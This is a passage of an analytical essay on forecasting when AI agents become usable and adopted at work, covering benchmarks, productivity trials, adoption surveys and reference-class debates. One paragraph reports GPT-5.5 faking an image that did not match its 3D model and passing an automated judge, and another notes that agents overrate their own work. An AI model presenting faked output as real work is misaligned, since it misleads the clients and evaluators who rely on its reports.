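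Kwa and colleagues found signs of this kind of improvement in transcripts of failed attempts. A version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, while the later model o1 did so in two of 32. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with eight for GPT-4, though the tasks o1 failed were harder.

The assumption that steps are independent is also wrong. It implies that an 80% horizon should be about three times shorter than a 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter. This is probably because tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent.

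METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that its success depended on the task and not just on chance. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, it would have succeeded in all six attempts on only one task in 64.

Repeated attempts won't help with tasks that an agent always fails. But an employer who knows which tasks the agent always completes can rely on it for those, even if its overall success rate is only 50%. Identifying those tasks takes the kind of trial and error in each workplace that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to cause delays.

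### Work that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on projects that people had already paid freelancers to do, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. Epoch AI reports that the index has 240 projects in 23 fields, worth more than $140,000 in total. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety. An agent succeeds on a project if human evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as the professional's.

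The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports later scores of 4.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates the last result to July 2026 and reports it as 16.1%.

Those scores correspond to an increase from six projects to 38 in about nine months, or a doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, the score would reach 100% by April 2027. Growth will presumably slow before then, because the index includes work that agents still can't do, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game.

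Better models account for only part of the increase. For the latest tests, the researchers gave agents a full desktop computer with over 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. They let Fable 5 spend $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the others. They also added a second agent to criticise the first one's work, because agents tend to overrate their own work. Customers could use these aids too, so the scores are still informative about deployment, but better models alone might not produce the same growth.

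AI critics also have limits. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that accurately estimated earlier models' overall success rates, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed only 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and the picture didn't match its 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch, and agents are weak at using 3D software. The same weakness would make it hard for an agent to correct the error in its own work.

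Time horizons don't apply to this kind of work. On the Remote Labor Index, agents are no less likely to succeed at projects that take people longer. So a forecaster can't infer from GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a work week on software tasks that agents can do a week of architecture work.

OpenAI's GDPval also has professionals compare an AI's work with a human expert's, on tasks from 44 occupations, but its scores are much higher. In OpenAI's first results, from September 2025, the best model matched or beat the expert on about 48% of tasks, and by that December OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2. The best agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index in autumn 2025, so the apparent size of the usability gap depends heavily on which work the test includes.

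Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI systems that improve on both tests to become more useful in practice too. They caution that a high score would not mean AI could take over a whole profession, because the tasks are so well defined and self-contained. A freelancer's client, for example, has already worked out what to ask for, and working that out is a large part of many jobs.

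Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* whether AI masters a few tasks suddenly or improves at many tasks together. They collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers across over 6,000 text-based tasks, and found mostly broad and continuous improvement. If that pattern holds, agents will become good enough for some of an occupation's tasks while others still need a person, so there won't be one date when they become usable across the whole occupation.

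Models have done less well in tests on organisations' own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI in late 2026, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. METR's November update included a task in which models designed new tests of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of these designs useful. The best models had still improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

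Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a similar gap between time horizons estimated from benchmarks and data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold increase takes about five doublings, or 18 months at the fastest recent rate. It could take longer at OpenAI, because Naam also finds that the company's internal horizon grew more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

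Some of this difference may come from who was timed. On fixes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A job that takes a contractor two hours could take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. If OpenAI and Google measure tasks by how long their own experienced staff need, their time horizon for a given agent should be much shorter than METR's.

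### Trials with software developers

An agent whose work needs correcting could still save a skilled user time. METR tested this in a trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on.

The developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed to complete tasks by 24%, but it increased that time by 19%. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut it by 20%.

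The slowdown is a dated result, since the developers used early-2025 tools on code they already understood. Their mistaken belief that AI had sped them up is more widely relevant. They couldn't tell whether AI had helped even when they had just finished the work, so surveys that ask workers how much time they save are weak evidence of productivity.

METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, according to *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably measure time for developers who ran several agents at once. The researchers consider the results unreliable and think they probably understate how much AI helps, since the developers who benefit most are likely to stay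 away.

The refusals are good evidence that developers had come to value the tools, but weaker evidence that the tools made them faster, since the first group had badly misjudged the tools' effect on their speed.

A pilot from November 2026 avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

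Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so it can't confirm or overturn the 2025 slowdown. If work with Opus 4.6 still took 19% longer than work without AI, as in the 2025 result, a further 1.8-fold speed-up would mean it took about a third less time than without AI (1.19/1.8 ≈ 0.66). This calculation mixes different people and tasks, and it is unusually easy to check whether a program runs faster, so the estimate is only a rough indication of how much the tools have improved.

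All these trials measure whether an agent is usable on a particular task at a particular date. They can't measure how long an organisation would take to adopt it, because the experimenters choose the task, supply the software and arrange for someone to judge the result.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million records of software work at 718 firms, comparing firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Adoption wasn't randomised, so early adopters may differ from the other firms. Both simple assistants and agents made programmers more productive at coding, but the firms' output rose by less than the coding gains would suggest.

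Code review was the bottleneck with agents. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. Malo and colleagues cite another study by Demirer and others in which AI increased the number of code changes more than the number of finished releases. To get the full benefit of an agent, a firm may have to reorganise how it checks work or wait for agents whose work needs less checking.

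## What surveys and usage records show about adoption

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. Altman gave both figures at OpenAI's developer conference, according to Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026.

Even this growth was slower than OpenAI had planned. The Information reported in July 2026 that ChatGPT was close to a billion weekly users, seven months after the company's target date. CTV News mentions increased competition. We can't convert the delay into an uplift without knowing when OpenAI set the target, but a developer can evidently expect adoption too soon even when people can try the product free in a browser.

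Meta's chief executive said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for its personal agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI opened its rival agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects.

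A count of accounts measures only access, or how many people could use a tool. It doesn't show how many people use it, how many depend on it so much that their work would suffer if it disappeared, or whether it has produced a measured benefit, meaning an improvement in output, cost or profit checked against a baseline. Access to a technology can be widespread when there is still little measured benefit.

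Far more people use ChatGPT than subscribe to it or use OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. When ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, OpenAI reported more than 50 million subscribers, or roughly one user in 18. Codex had more than 2 million weekly users, about one for every 450 people using ChatGPT. Many programmers use other companies' agents, but most people who used AI were clearly using a chatbot.

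About 55% of American workers use AI on the job, according to Census Bureau data in CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* (2026). The most common use, at 37%, was searching for information or technical help, followed by drafting text and generating ideas. In an earlier Census survey, from June 2025, only 4.5% of adults reported using AI instead of hiring someone, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026).

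### Why estimates of business adoption differ so much

The Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of American businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the question from AI use "in producing goods or services" to use in "any business function", and the figure jumped to about 18%. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that the figure under the new wording rose from 17.3% that month to 24.6% in early October 2026.

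Short stretches of this series can be misleading. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart that seemed to show AI use falling at large companies. Willison (2026) updated the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, use had risen from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. Because the wording changed, we can't follow the dip across the gap, but it clearly wasn't the start of a long decline.

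The wording changed again on 19 October, when the Bureau, following an executive order, began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to mean AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) puts the share of unsure firms at 13.9%, up from 10–11% at the end of 2025. Nobody has established that the new name caused the increase, but forecasters should be careful comparing figures from before and after the change.

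Other surveys give much higher figures for the same months. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three of them. The table adds a figure from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper.

| What the survey measured, late 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI (Census Bureau) | 18% |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
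| Workers who use generative AI at work (household survey) | 41% |
| Workers who used it daily in the previous week (same survey) | 12% |
| Share of workers whose firm uses language models (survey of executives) | 54% |
| Share of workers whose firm uses any AI (same survey) | 78% |

Allen attributes much of the difference to firm size. Firms with at least 250 employees are the most likely to use AI, and they make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers. Counting firms therefore gives a much lower adoption figure than counting the people who work at them.

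But weighting the Census figure by employment raises it only from 18% to 32%. That closes 14 points of the 60-point gap between 18% and 78%, so most of the gap must have other causes. Allen suggests several. People answering the Census survey may think that only substantial use counts. Executives may know more about what happens across their firm, and may also feel pressure to say that it uses AI.

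Payment records don't depend on what people choose to report, but they have other limits. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September 2026, but its data come from customers of Ramp, a company that handles business spending. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, gives the exact figure as 55.9% and explains that it excludes free tools and can't show whether anyone used what the firm bought. The Census Bureau's nationally representative figure for about the same time was less than half as high.

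The share of workers who used AI daily, 12%, is more useful for forecasting operational deployment than any of the higher figures. Agents running in the background could still change a firm's results without many daily users, and none of these surveys would measure that well.

### Why wide use has produced little measured benefit

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 69% of firms used AI. Yet 89% of the executives reported no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment.

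Low use helps explain this. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If that were typical of all staff, it would be less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Even if AI doubled what people produced in those hours, the firm's total output would rise by less than 4%, which an executive could easily miss among the other things that affect sales.

The consultancy McKinsey found a similar split among 1,719 respondents in May and June 2026 (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Eighty percent said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier. About 6% attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its impact significant.

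Some of the personal gains may be imaginary, since the developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Others may be real but not raise the firm's profits. If an analyst finishes a report on Tuesday instead of Thursday, profits rise only if someone needed it sooner or the analyst uses the extra two days for something valuable. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) found that 84% of companies had not redesigned jobs around AI, so many of them had probably not decided what to do with the time saved.

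In the Census working paper, 57% of the firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer of the roughly 15 business functions the Bureau asks about, which include finance, marketing and customer service. Most of these firms could probably keep operating without it.

### How many pilots reach production

Companies usually test an AI system in a pilot before putting it into production, which means using it for real work. Deloitte, which sells AI consulting, surveyed 3,235 directors and senior executives in 24 countries, all directly involved in their organisation's AI work. A quarter said their organisation had moved at least 40% of its AI experiments into production.

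The News International's *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026) treats Deloitte's 25% as the success rate for pilots, but it is the share of companies that put at least 40% of their pilots into production. If every company had put 39% of its pilots into production, Deloitte's figure would have been zero. The average company's rate could be anywhere from 10% to almost 55%. It would be 10% if a quarter of companies put exactly 40% of their pilots into production and the rest put none, and almost 55% if a quarter put all of them into production and the rest just under 40%.

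*The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by NANDA, an MIT project that develops technology for networks of AI agents, drew on interviews with people at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders and a review of more than 300 public AI projects. It reported that 60% of organisations had evaluated AI systems built for a particular task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had one in production. By these numbers, 75% of the organisations that piloted a system had not got it into production. Many people cite the report as finding that 95% of pilots fail, but that figure includes organisations that never ran a pilot.

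NANDA also defined success strictly. A system had to have a marked effect on productivity or profit, and the researchers looked for returns six months after the pilot. The 5% excludes general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which nearly 40% of organisations had deployed. The small sample and the researchers' interest in a new kind of agent are further reasons not to treat 95% as a base rate.

The share of firms that have abandoned a project is also misleading, because a firm that runs many pilots will probably drop at least one. Hale (2026) reports in *'Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data'* that over half of firms have abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. Even if each pilot had a 95% chance of surviving, a firm with 14 pilots would have about even odds of abandoning one or more (1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 51%).

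These rates depend on three choices:

- **What the researchers count.** They may count pilots, firms that ran pilots, or all firms.
- **How long they wait.** A system that needs 18 months to become useful is a failure after six.
- **What counts as success.** Being in routine use is much easier to achieve than raising profits.

Jørgensen's estimate that 10–20% of IT projects never finish or bring little benefit is not a fair baseline for AI pilots, because it covers full projects. A pilot is an inexpensive way to find out whether a full project is worthwhile, so a company that ends three pilots out of four may be choosing well. A fair comparison would need the failure rate of ordinary IT pilots over the same period, using the same definition of failure, but organisations rarely track even the full projects they cancel.

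### How well firms predict their own adoption

Among Deloitte's respondents, 25% had already moved at least 40% of their experiments into production, and 54% expected to reach that level within three to six months. Yet most respondents thought it would take more than a year to resolve the main challenges facing their priority AI projects. This resembles Fox's two forecasts for the curriculum team, where the same person gave an optimistic date and had good reasons to doubt it.

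Deloitte's survey took place in August and September 2025, so the deadline passed by March 2026. McKinsey's results suggest progress was slower than Deloitte's respondents had expected. The share of McKinsey's respondents who said their organisation was scaling AI across the enterprise rose from 38% to 44% in a year. The two surveys use different definitions and samples, so the comparison is only a rough check.

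Firms have been better at predicting whether they would use AI at all. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) compared the forecasts firms gave the Census Bureau with actual use six months later. The average error was within 2 percentage points, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, which published the paper. An error of that size can still be large relative to actual use, because for most of the period no more than about 10% of firms used AI. In late 2023, for example, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, TechInformed reports.

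Highfill and Samuels found that firms at first adopted AI more slowly than they expected, then briefly faster, and then at close to the expected pace. Adoption may now be slightly ahead of expectations again. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20–23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By early October, 24.6% were using it.

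Predictions about AI's effects on firms have been much less accurate. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the next year. In 2026, only about half as many reported that it had, but the share expecting cuts in the coming year rose to 39%.

A forecast that AI will change a firm's results needs a larger uplift than a forecast that the firm will use AI, because it depends on a reorganisation that the firm may not have planned yet. A firm that expects to be using AI in six months may already have a subscription or a budget, so its forecast needs little correction.

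### What slowed the early adopters

In *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, Lazzaro (2026) interviewed executives at companies that ranked near the top of a Fortune list for their use of agents. The executives describe false starts, even though their companies are a favourable sample and two of them, Salesforce and Adobe, also sell agents.

Kyndryl, a technology services company, spent its first year counting its AI agents. Its chief information officer says the count "wasn't telling me the true story", and the company switched to looking at whole business processes. Salesforce, whose chief executive had predicted a billion agents, cut its own from hundreds to a few that it thought would bring specific benefits. Better models might not have prevented either mistake, because the companies had not decided which jobs the agents should do.

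The mining company Freeport-McMoRan chose its targets more carefully, looking for work that was frequent, laborious and dependent on data, and it set a measure of success for each agent. Its best result so far is in sales invoices, which are complicated because the price depends on the by-products in each load of material. Agents spent six months processing about $500 million of invoices for one product line, and the company reports significant savings. It now plans to extend them to other lines. So even an agent that works can take many months to spread within a single department.

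Deloitte describes why moving from pilot to production takes so long. A small team can run a pilot in a few months on cleaned-up data, separate from the company's other systems. Production requires connections to those systems, security reviews, compliance checks and continuous monitoring. Deloitte says that work estimated at three months can stretch to 18. That is six times the estimate, and twice the top of Todd's range for company leaders' predictions. Deloitte offers the figure as an illustration and doesn't say how often such delays happen.

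Companies also have to decide how much an AI agent may do without human approval. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey by the technology publication VentureBeat. In July 2026, 75% of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents either let them make some changes to live computer systems without human review or were building systems to allow it within a year. That share fell to 56% in August, while the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

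The fall is too large to be due to chance alone, but it probably overstates how much companies changed their minds. VentureBeat surveyed a different, self-selected group of its readers and panel members each month, and only about 118 of the 140 people in August worked at organisations with autonomous agents. More of the August group made final purchasing decisions, but the figure fell among those buyers too, from 88% to 61%. The figure combines current practice with plans, so it could fall without any company taking permission away from an agent. In August, 32% already allowed unreviewed changes, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes.

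Among respondents whose organisations tested AI before release, 61% said that at least once in the past year an agent or feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed. After such a failure, a firm may add human review, which makes the agent safer to use but reduces the labour it saves.

### Permission from outside the firm

Some agents also need a regulator's approval. On 5 October 2026, a pilot began in Utah in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes how supervision loosens in stages:

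1. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. A doctor reviews the decisions afterwards, up to the 500th patient.
3. A doctor then checks a weekly sample.

The stages depend on the number of patients, so a popular service could pass through them quickly. With ten new patients a day, the first would last ten days and the second another 40. The limits on what the system can prescribe matter more, since it can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Utah already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications, but renewing a prescription is a smaller decision than starting one. If regulators approve new drugs, conditions and states one at a time, AI prescribing could begin years before it becomes common.

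A government can also reverse deployment. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes this as a de facto licensing system, although the administration says its framework is voluntary.

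Customers couldn't use the models during those 19 days, although the models were just as capable as before. A developer controls access centrally, so it can cut off every user at once as well as upgrade them all at once.

The withdrawal also came close to directly testing how much firms depended on the two models. A firm that had built its work around one of them might have had to stop, but it would have lost little if its agents could run on an older model or a competitor's. Firms that want to rely on agents therefore have a reason to test a second model and keep a manual process ready, both of which take time to set up.

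## Which past cases AI agents resemble

A company that uses an AI agent to check its suppliers' invoices is running an IT project, adopting a general-purpose technology, subscribing to a software product and relying on a promise from a young industry. Each description puts the agent in a different reference class, and each class leads to a different forecast of how long the work will take. This is known as the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes, and forecasters can't choose between them from the data alone.

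AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* shows that the choice of reference class can change a forecast by centuries. One way to forecast human-level AI is to ask researchers how far their subfield has come, then assume that progress will continue at the same pace. If a researcher thinks the field covered 10% of the distance in 20 years, the rest would take another 180 years. By this method, answers that the economist Robin Hanson collected between 2012 and 2017 give 372 years, while a 2016 expert survey gives 36. The 2016 survey's figure rises to 142 years when counting only people with at least 20 years in their subfield, and falls to 32 when counting only answers about deep learning or machine learning as a whole. There is a reasonable case for each group, since veterans have seen more of the field's history and much of the progress was happening in machine learning.

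Flyvbjerg admits that choosing a reference class is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies. He also argues that the outside view helps most with projects an organisation has never tried before, because those attract the most optimism. Most such projects, like a city's first tram line, use technology with a long record elsewhere. AI agents are new to everyone, so organisations adopting them will have the most trouble finding a reference class, even though they need one most.

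### The argument over outside views

Hanson has long argued for taking an outside view of AI, even without a close precedent. In 2005 he suggested a reference class of events that supposedly resemble nothing before them. Forecasters could collect past predictions of such events, then check how many came true and how long they took.

Hanson later used a class of much larger events. His 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, treats history as a series of abrupt changes in growth. By his figures, the human population doubled every 230,000 years under hunting and every 860 years under farming, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Those speed-ups were roughly 270-fold and 57-fold. Another in that range would cut the doubling time to between three and 14 weeks, though Hanson's own extrapolation gave one to two weeks. This class provides some evidence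 about growth after a transition but almost none about when one will start.

Hanson based his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive on his survey of researchers. Many of the answers in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* said that the field had moved 5% to 10% of the way to human level in 20 years, so he concluded that human-level AI was at least a century away. He still thought so in 2019. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that the current boom looked like earlier ones from the outside, because each time people had pointed to impressive demonstrations as their main evidence.

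Hanson's outside-view forecasts have done badly on AI capabilities. In 2013 the researcher Claire Cardie told him that natural language processing had come 20% of the way in 20 years. At that rate the rest would take another 80 years, but fluent chatbots arrived nine years later. His point about demonstrations is still useful for forecasting deployment dates, because a system can demo well long before an accounts department can depend on it.

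Hanson also noticed that experts give much later dates for people losing their jobs than for computers being able to do the work. He asked, "If computers can do everything cheaper, then they will, right?" In the large survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but the median for full automation of labour was 2116. A deployment lag justifies part of this 69-year gap, but past technologies took an average of only 41 to 47 years to get from invention to a new country, so Hanson is probably right that the experts were also being inconsistent.

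The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected Hanson's 2005 proposal at once, arguing in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (Yudkowsky 2005) that a reference class has to be obvious before anyone has an answer in mind. Kahneman's curriculum team obviously belonged with other curriculum teams, but whoever assembles a class of "unprecedented" events already knows roughly what it will show. Yudkowsky asked why Hanson didn't use some other class, such as predictions by people whose names end in "N".

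Yudkowsky (2010) developed the objection in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. He accepted the experiments on the planning fallacy. In one, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people without such plans expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Asking them when they had finished last year would have produced a better forecast, because one year's Christmas shopping is much like another's. He argued that self-improving AI has no similar past cases to forecast from.

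When people don't agree on which past cases are comparable, they play what Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis". One blogger classed the arrival of superhuman AI with beliefs in a coming new world, which had a success rate of 0%. Hanson compared it with the arrival of farming and industry, and Yudkowsky said he could instead compare it with the origin of life. His main complaint was that people say "outside view" to end the argument, as if experiments on predicting when people will finish their shopping had proved that their class was the right one.

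Hanson answered in the comments that he had kept arguing for years and had never tried to stop anyone else. He saw inside and outside views as a continuum, and thought the real issue was how well grounded each side's abstractions were. Yudkowsky suggested listing the underlying events without their labels and asking how much we can infer from them about the new case.

Similar past cases are a good guide to when people will finish their Christmas shopping. Deployment dates are much closer to that kind of problem than the arrival of superhuman AI is. A bank that has installed 30 accounting systems has a decent set of cases for forecasting the next installation, and a developer that has announced several agent launches has a small set of its own. Factory electrification would fail Yudkowsky's test for a reference class. His rule that the class should be obvious also suggests a simple safeguard.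 Forecasters can write down the reference class before looking up its outcomes.

His alternative is less useful here. In *The Weak Inside View*, he reasons from causes to a qualitative prediction, such as a speed-up, without attaching numbers. In 2005 he thought anyone who tried to put a date on AI's arrival was "screwed". But a finance director deciding whether to renew a contract for manual invoice processing needs a date, and an imperfect reference class gives a better estimate than using no reference class.

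Daniel Kokotajlo wanted to drop the term "outside view". In *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021), he wrote that people around him used it for reference-class forecasting, but also for extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to a crowd, correcting for a bias, or distrusting anything that sounded like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class, and he thought the rest drew their credibility from evidence about reference classes.

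The evidence on deployment is just as mixed. The IT schedule figures come from more than a thousand projects and form a real reference class. Electrification is an analogy, Kokotajlo's word for a comparison with fewer cases and weaker similarities. Todd's multiplier for company leaders is a bias correction, and METR's time horizons are a trend. Someone who says agents are years away "on the outside view" could be relying on any of these, some of which deserve more trust than others.

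A critical review under Kokotajlo's essay objects that people also misuse the words "truth" and "entropy", which is no reason to give them up. Another reader finds it helpful to distinguish between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's milder advice, to say more specifically what one means, "very sensible", but stood by his original version. The milder advice is enough for forecasting deployment dates, because a forecaster who states which cases went into the estimate has given the information Kokotajlo wants.

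### What happened to promises about cultured meat

Cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells, is another young industry with a record of public promises. Sergey Brin largely funded the first cultured-meat burger in 2013, a year after his prediction about self-driving cars. The burger cost €250,000, according to The Week's *Decline of the lab-grown meat industry* (2026).

In *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, Dullaghan collected 273 public predictions, most of them from cultured-meat companies. By a January 2022 update, 90 predictions about products going on sale had reached their deadlines. Ten were right, and the other 80 were too early.

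Even ten is a generous count of the successful predictions. Some of them were only that a product was at least two or three years away, so a late product could not have proved them wrong. Most of the others came true because a private members' club in Singapore began serving a chicken nugget in December 2020. The maker sold the nuggets at a loss, and volunteers who later tried to buy them couldn't get any.

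Three of the missed predictions give enough detail to estimate how late they were:

| Promise | Time promised | Time taken | Multiplier | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just, February 2018: first product on sale by the end of the year | 10 months | 34 months | 3.4 | 24 months |
| Just, early 2019: first product on sale in Asia that year | 10 months | 22 months | 2.2 | 12 months |
| Memphis Meats, January 2016: products on the market within five years | 60 months | 89 months, to US approval | 1.5 | 29 months |

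These multipliers are close to Todd's range of one to three for AI leaders. The promise with the longest timeline has the smallest multiplier, which suggests that stretching every date by the same ratio would overcorrect the distant ones. But three cases are too few to establish this, and because they all come from a list of missed promises, we can't use them to estimate how late a typical promise is.

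Memphis Meats, now Upside Foods, has taken longer to meet its promises about scale. In 2018 the company aimed to match grocery-store meat at $3 to $4 a pound by 2021. *Cultivated meat company Upside Foods reaches commercial-scale launch* (Ataman, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company began selling chicken more widely to Californian restaurants, university dining programmes and corporate campuses. The chicken is blended with plant ingredients and costs about as much as premium organic chicken, and Upside expects to reach grocery stores only in the "mid term". Some products may never reach the market at all, since companies can fail first. Upside's competitor Believer Meats was defunct by June 2026, according to *Upside Foods eyes factory of defunct cultivated-protein peer Believer Meats* (Harvey, 2026).

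People in the field disagree about the cause. Friedrich (2026), in *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic*, blames scarce finance, slow approvals and bans in several US states. He is a longtime advocate of the technology, but he cites a claim by the company behind the 2013 burger that its costs have fallen by a factor of 100,000, to about €8 a pound by his calculation. A former cultured-meat scientist who commented on Dullaghan's post thinks instead that the technical problems were much harder than most people knew or would admit.

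How well the cultured-meat record applies to AI agents depends largely on which explanation of the delay is right. Software that reads invoices needs no steel tanks or food regulators, so if those caused most of the delay, the record makes agents look slower than they will be. Overconfidence about difficult technical problems and the need to excite investors could easily carry over to agents.

The futurist Anders Sandberg suspected that pessimists about a technology seldom publish dates, which would make any collection of predictions look too optimistic. This bias would be a serious flaw in a survey of expert opinion, but it matters much less when the new case is itself a company's public promise, because that promise is subject to the same selection as the past predictions.

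Sceptical forecasts can also mislead. In *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050"*, Manheim (2025) found the 2022 forecast's methods sound but its conclusion too pessimistic, given falling input costs and an emerging luxury market.

### How the candidate classes compare

| Reference class | Milestone it measures | Delay it implies | How AI agents differ |
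|---|---|---|---|
| Large IT projects | Delivery of a system, compared with the approved plan | Half finish on time, and about 12% take more than twice as long as planned | The developer may not know at the start whether an agent can do the task reliably |
| General-purpose technologies | Arrival in a country, or a large share of use | Decades for electricity, but two to seven years for recent mobile networks | Customers can get access at once and have little to build |
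| Consumer software | Number of users | Two months for ChatGPT to reach 100 million, though it reached later targets late | An agent at work needs access to company systems and permission to act |
| Regulated medical products | Approval, then use by doctors | Eight years after Hinton's remark, about half of surveyed radiologists used any AI tool | Most office tasks need no regulator's approval |
| AI leaders' own past dates | Whatever the leader claimed, often in loose terms | One to three times the stated time | Very similar cases, but only a handful of them |
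| Cultured-meat promises | First sale | 80 of 90 predictions missed their dates | Agents are already on sale and need no factories |

Much of the disagreement in this table comes from the different milestones in the second column. Classes that measure time to a first delivery or sale usually imply delays of months or a few years, while those that measure time to widespread use can imply decades. Consumer software appears to be an exception because its milestone, signing up, is very easy to reach.

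The blogger Scott Alexander, another author of *AI 2027*, starts from personal computers as his reference class. In *My AI Opinions*, he estimates the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most. Because AI has spread faster so far, he settles on a median of ten years, with a 25% chance that the gap is under three. He says, half-jokingly, that he picked ten partly so that economists wouldn't shout at him. He thinks regulation could lengthen the gap, although it delayed Waymo by only about five years, and that capable AI could shorten it by managing its own adoption.

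### A forecast for one office task

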